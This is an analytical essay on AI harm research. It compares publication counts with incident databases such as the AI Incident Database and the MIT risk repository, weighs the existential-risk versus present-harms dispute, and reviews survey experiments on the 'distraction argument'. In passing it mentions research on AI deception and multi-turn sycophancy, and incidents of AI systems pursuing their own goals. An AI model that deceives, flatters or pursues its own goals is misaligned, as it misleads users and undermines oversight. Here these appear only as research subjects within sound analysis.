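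Spending like this could eventually make deception as easy to study as racial bias in risk scores. Researchers would then publish many more papers on deception, apparently because it is easy to study, even though the growth began with a funder's decision.

More benchmarks don't always measure more harms. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors accounted for most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. An agent that improved a model's scores on all eight benchmarks might be working on only a few underlying problems.

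Some harms can't be measured even with more funding, since researchers can't observe human extinction and then compare remedies. Other harms are hard to measure because researchers lack access to data. A company could use its records to study whether lonely people come to depend on its chatbot, but an outsider usually can't. Chalkidis and Søgaard also blamed the slow development of dependence, which makes it harder to measure but not impossible. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark that already measures sycophancy over several turns of a conversation.

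To find out how much measurability matters apart from funders' preferences, we would need a dataset created for another purpose. The COMPAS dataset comes close, because ProPublica's journalists obtained and published the defendants' records in 2016 for a news investigation, not to steer computer scientists. Within five years, it was one of the most used datasets at FAccT. But interest in fairness was already growing, so the records may have affected which example researchers used more than how many of them studied discrimination. Comparing the growth of research on risk scores with that of research on a similar harm that had no public data, such as wrongful welfare decisions, would help separate these two effects.

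## Research compared with recorded harms

The most obvious way to judge whether researchers study the right harms is to compare their work with the harm AI has already done. The best-known record of that harm is the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020 and collects news reports of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report. Editors review the submissions and merge reports of the same event into a single incident. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The yearly total had stayed under 100 until 2022.

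Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, used a language model to sort the incidents by type of harm. The database lists his results for 988 of them:

| Type of harm | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 283 | 29% |
| System failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
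| Overreliance on AI, and socioeconomic and environmental harm | 40 | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 193 of the malicious cases. In 253 of the 261 system failures, the system just didn't work well enough, as when a self-driving car fails to detect a cyclist.

### Comparing papers with incidents

We can set these figures beside the 6,408 ethics and safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed. Privacy and surveillance is the main topic of 976 of them:

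share of papers: 976 ÷ 6,408 = 15.2%

share of incidents: 76 ÷ 988 = 7.7%

ratio: 15.2 ÷ 7.7 ≈ 2.0

Privacy's share of the research is about twice its share of the recorded incidents. For fairness, the ratio is about 1.25. For misinformation, with 187 papers, it is only 0.26, so researchers seem to neglect misinformation.

The categories don't match well enough to support that conclusion. Of the 109 misinformation incidents, 105 involve false or misleading information that a system produced or spread by accident, such as a chatbot's invented answer. Silva and Oduro put papers on truthfulness under reliability, which is not part of the 6,408. The privacy incidents include attacks on AI systems, but they count papers on attacks against language models as red-teaming. Adding those 422 red-teaming papers to privacy would raise its ratio from 2.0 to 2.8.

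Fraud and scams account for a fifth of the incidents, yet none of Silva and Oduro's 39 topics covers them. The field may be neglecting these harms, or the list of topics may just be incomplete. Research on detecting deepfakes, the realistic fake videos that many scammers use, often appears at computer-vision and security conferences, which Silva and Oduro did not include.

### What lists of risks include

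*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by applying the same categories to all its data. It compares 869 incidents with two sources of expert opinion. Developers' opinions come from 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, the documents that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Researchers' opinions come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks named in other authors' lists and frameworks, which then contained 967 risks from 43 documents.

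| Type of harm | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Discrimination and system failures make up the rest of each column, at 81% of developers' mentions, 51% of incidents and about 40% of researchers' risks. Rao and colleagues, some of them at Nokia Bell Labs, conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. They don't fault researchers for giving so much space to socioeconomic harm, which takes longer to appear and is harder to trace.

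*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a poor measure of what researchers study, because a risk that can take years to study takes only one line to list. It also excludes any document about a single category of risk, which rules out most papers on fairness. It is better evidence of which risks people remember when they try to list them all.

By March 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. More than 75% of the documents covered system failures, and a similar share covered socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems themselves. The average document included 8 of the 24 narrower types of risk. In the first version, 63% of documents mentioned unfair discrimination but only 12% mentioned damage to the wider information ecosystem, according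 to MIT CSAIL. Slattery and colleagues compiled the repository, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk. They did not record how likely or severe each risk is.

### Why incident counts are a poor baseline

The number of recorded incidents depends on who collects them. The OECD's monitor, which automatically searches news in several languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and high-profile cases.

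The database also depends on what journalists find interesting. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that all reporting combined covers only a fraction of the harm people experience. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) notes that new laws in the EU and California require developers to report only the most serious incidents.

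Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from incident records, because changes such as lower wages and higher electricity use don't happen on a single date that a journalist can report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses Mylius's classifications, has never shown more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in a year, so its counts are not a reasonable measure of how much AI has affected the economy.

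Every incident also counts the same, however severe it was. One entry concerns a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll, and another a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026, and an editor could reasonably record that whole episode as one incident. People who rated the severity of an earlier set of 99 incidents judged 46 negligible and 6 severe.

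The MIT tracker now rates severity from 1 to 5 for ten types of harm, which helps, but a scale can't establish how many emptied bank accounts are as bad as one death. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* also warns that nobody has systematically validated the tracker's classifications.

The mix of recorded incidents changes faster than researchers can change topics. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often. Since then, deepfake videos have appeared in more incidents than all three combined. In an earlier version of the tracker, malicious use made up 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. A doctoral student who chose to study facial recognition in 2021 because of its recorded harms would have found a very different mix of incidents by the time she graduated.

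Research can also affect how many harms are recorded. For example, no single defendant could have noticed the bias that ProPublica reported in COMPAS scores. If researchers look hard for discrimination, they will find more of it, and the additional incidents will seem to justify the research. If they then find a remedy that works, there will be fewer incidents, and the same research will seem excessive. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025, but that may be because journalists were covering deepfakes instead.

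The most serious problem for AI safety is that a database of past events can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Rao and colleagues found that under 1% of incidents involved an AI system pursuing its own goals. This is some evidence about the systems people have used so far, but little evidence about more capable ones. A city that has never flooded may still need a flood barrier, and engineers can estimate the risk from rainfall and the height of the river. Nobody has an equally good way to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, which is why the disagreement is hard to resolve.

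Incident records are therefore more useful for spotting harms that researchers may have missed, such as scams, than for deciding how many papers each harm deserves.

### The dispute over priorities

Critics of existential-risk research don't base their case on incident counts. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the AI safety movement grew out of seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and that these ideologies have roots in early twentieth-century eugenics. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, their supporters promise a utopia for all humanity and fear an apocalypse, but the fear mostly makes them want to build superintelligence first.

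Silva and Oduro add that, in this way of thinking, a harm counts as a catastrophe rather than mere bias because of who suffers, not how severe it is. They point to the frameworks in which AI companies list the dangers that would lead them to add safeguards. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

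The link to eugenics is a weak reason to think extinction is unlikely, because an idea's history can't show whether the idea is true. The link is a better reason to ask who decides what counts as a catastrophe. A company that sets a threshold for help with biological weapons but none for discrimination has chosen whose safety requires action.

People who put extinction first argue that more is at stake. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The same year, Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks of language models that Gebru had described. Hinton replied that digital intelligence replacing people was a "more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

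Tegmark's point applies to anything that could kill everyone, including an asteroid, so we can't use it to decide how many people should work on AI. That number depends on how likely extinction is and how far research would reduce the risk. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. If that is even roughly right, the risk deserves a great deal of research, but the estimate is a judgement about something nobody has observed.

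A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A reply, *Big bang, low bar*, objected to dismissing that danger. Its title suggests that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be for us to take it seriously. The editorial's supporters could answer that almost any project can claim to prevent an unlikely disaster.

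Others reject the choice between studying current harms and studying existential risk. Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Kasirzadeh has argued that existential risk can also build up gradually, through many smaller harms that weaken a society until it can't recover. If so, research on misinformation or surveillance could also reduce existential risk. The two sides' goals would then be more compatible, though a funder with money for only one project would still have to choose between them.

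### Testing the distraction argument

The distraction argument is a separate claim that talking about existential risk takes attention or money away from other harms. Someone could believe that extinction matters most and still accept this claim.

The best direct test so far is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

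Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

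The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

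| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, in perceived impact in the second study, just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in the third study rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

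This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening story about extinction makes people forget about bias. The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, since Hoes and Gilardi found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. They also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect.

### Why public concern doesn't settle what happens to research

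The experiments test whether concern is limited, but the dispute among researchers is mostly about money, jobs and time, which are certainly limited. Survey respondents can rate every harm 9 out of 10, but a foundation with $10 million can't give the full amount to both fairness and alignment. A university with one vacant post can't hire two people, and a student has only one thesis to write. A programme officer could be as worried about discrimination as ever and still spend the money on something else.

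However, even when the budget is limited, funding AI safety doesn't necessarily reduce funding for AI ethics. Coefficient Giving's main donors also support global health and farm animal welfare, so the money they move into AI safety may come from those causes. Public attention to AI can also increase the budget for both fields. The foundations behind Humanity AI pledged $500 million after extinction had become a prominent topic, though we don't know what they would have pledged otherwise.

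The evidence from governments is mixed on whether fear of extinction displaces attention to present harms. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Five months later, President Biden's executive order on AI still dealt with discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers. The British AI institute's decision in 2025 to stop focusing on bias looks more like displacement. But the government gave priority to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, so fear of extinction was at most part of the reason.

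Silva and Oduro suggest that distraction could affect research less directly, because company safety frameworks determine which tests get built, and those tests influence which projects researchers can fund and publish. A fairness researcher could then lose support even if everyone around her still cared about fairness. This is plausible, but Silva and Oduro did not test it.

The publication counts give the distraction argument only limited support. Ethics lost share at the machine-learning and language conferences in 2025, but the number of ethics papers kept growing. Ethics papers focused on race increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025. The share of ethics papers published at the three specialist venues fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, so ethics researchers were not withdrawing to their own conferences.

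A rough calculation shows how large any displacement could be. Ethics made up about 5% of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences in 2023–24. If it had kept that share in 2025, there would have been:

0.05 × 19,701 ≈ 985 ethics papers

The actual number of ethics papers was 836, about 150 fewer than expected. Safety papers increased by about 700 that year across all ten conferences. Even if all the missing ethics papers had become safety papers, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase. The true fraction could be higher if ethics' share of papers would otherwise have grown, or zero if it fell for some other reason.

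Counting papers can't show whether particular people changed fields. That would require following researchers who published on ethics in 2020–22 and comparing how many had moved to safety by 2025 with how many had moved to subjects unrelated to harm. Ideally, the comparison would use papers written before the NSF's grant cancellations could affect them.
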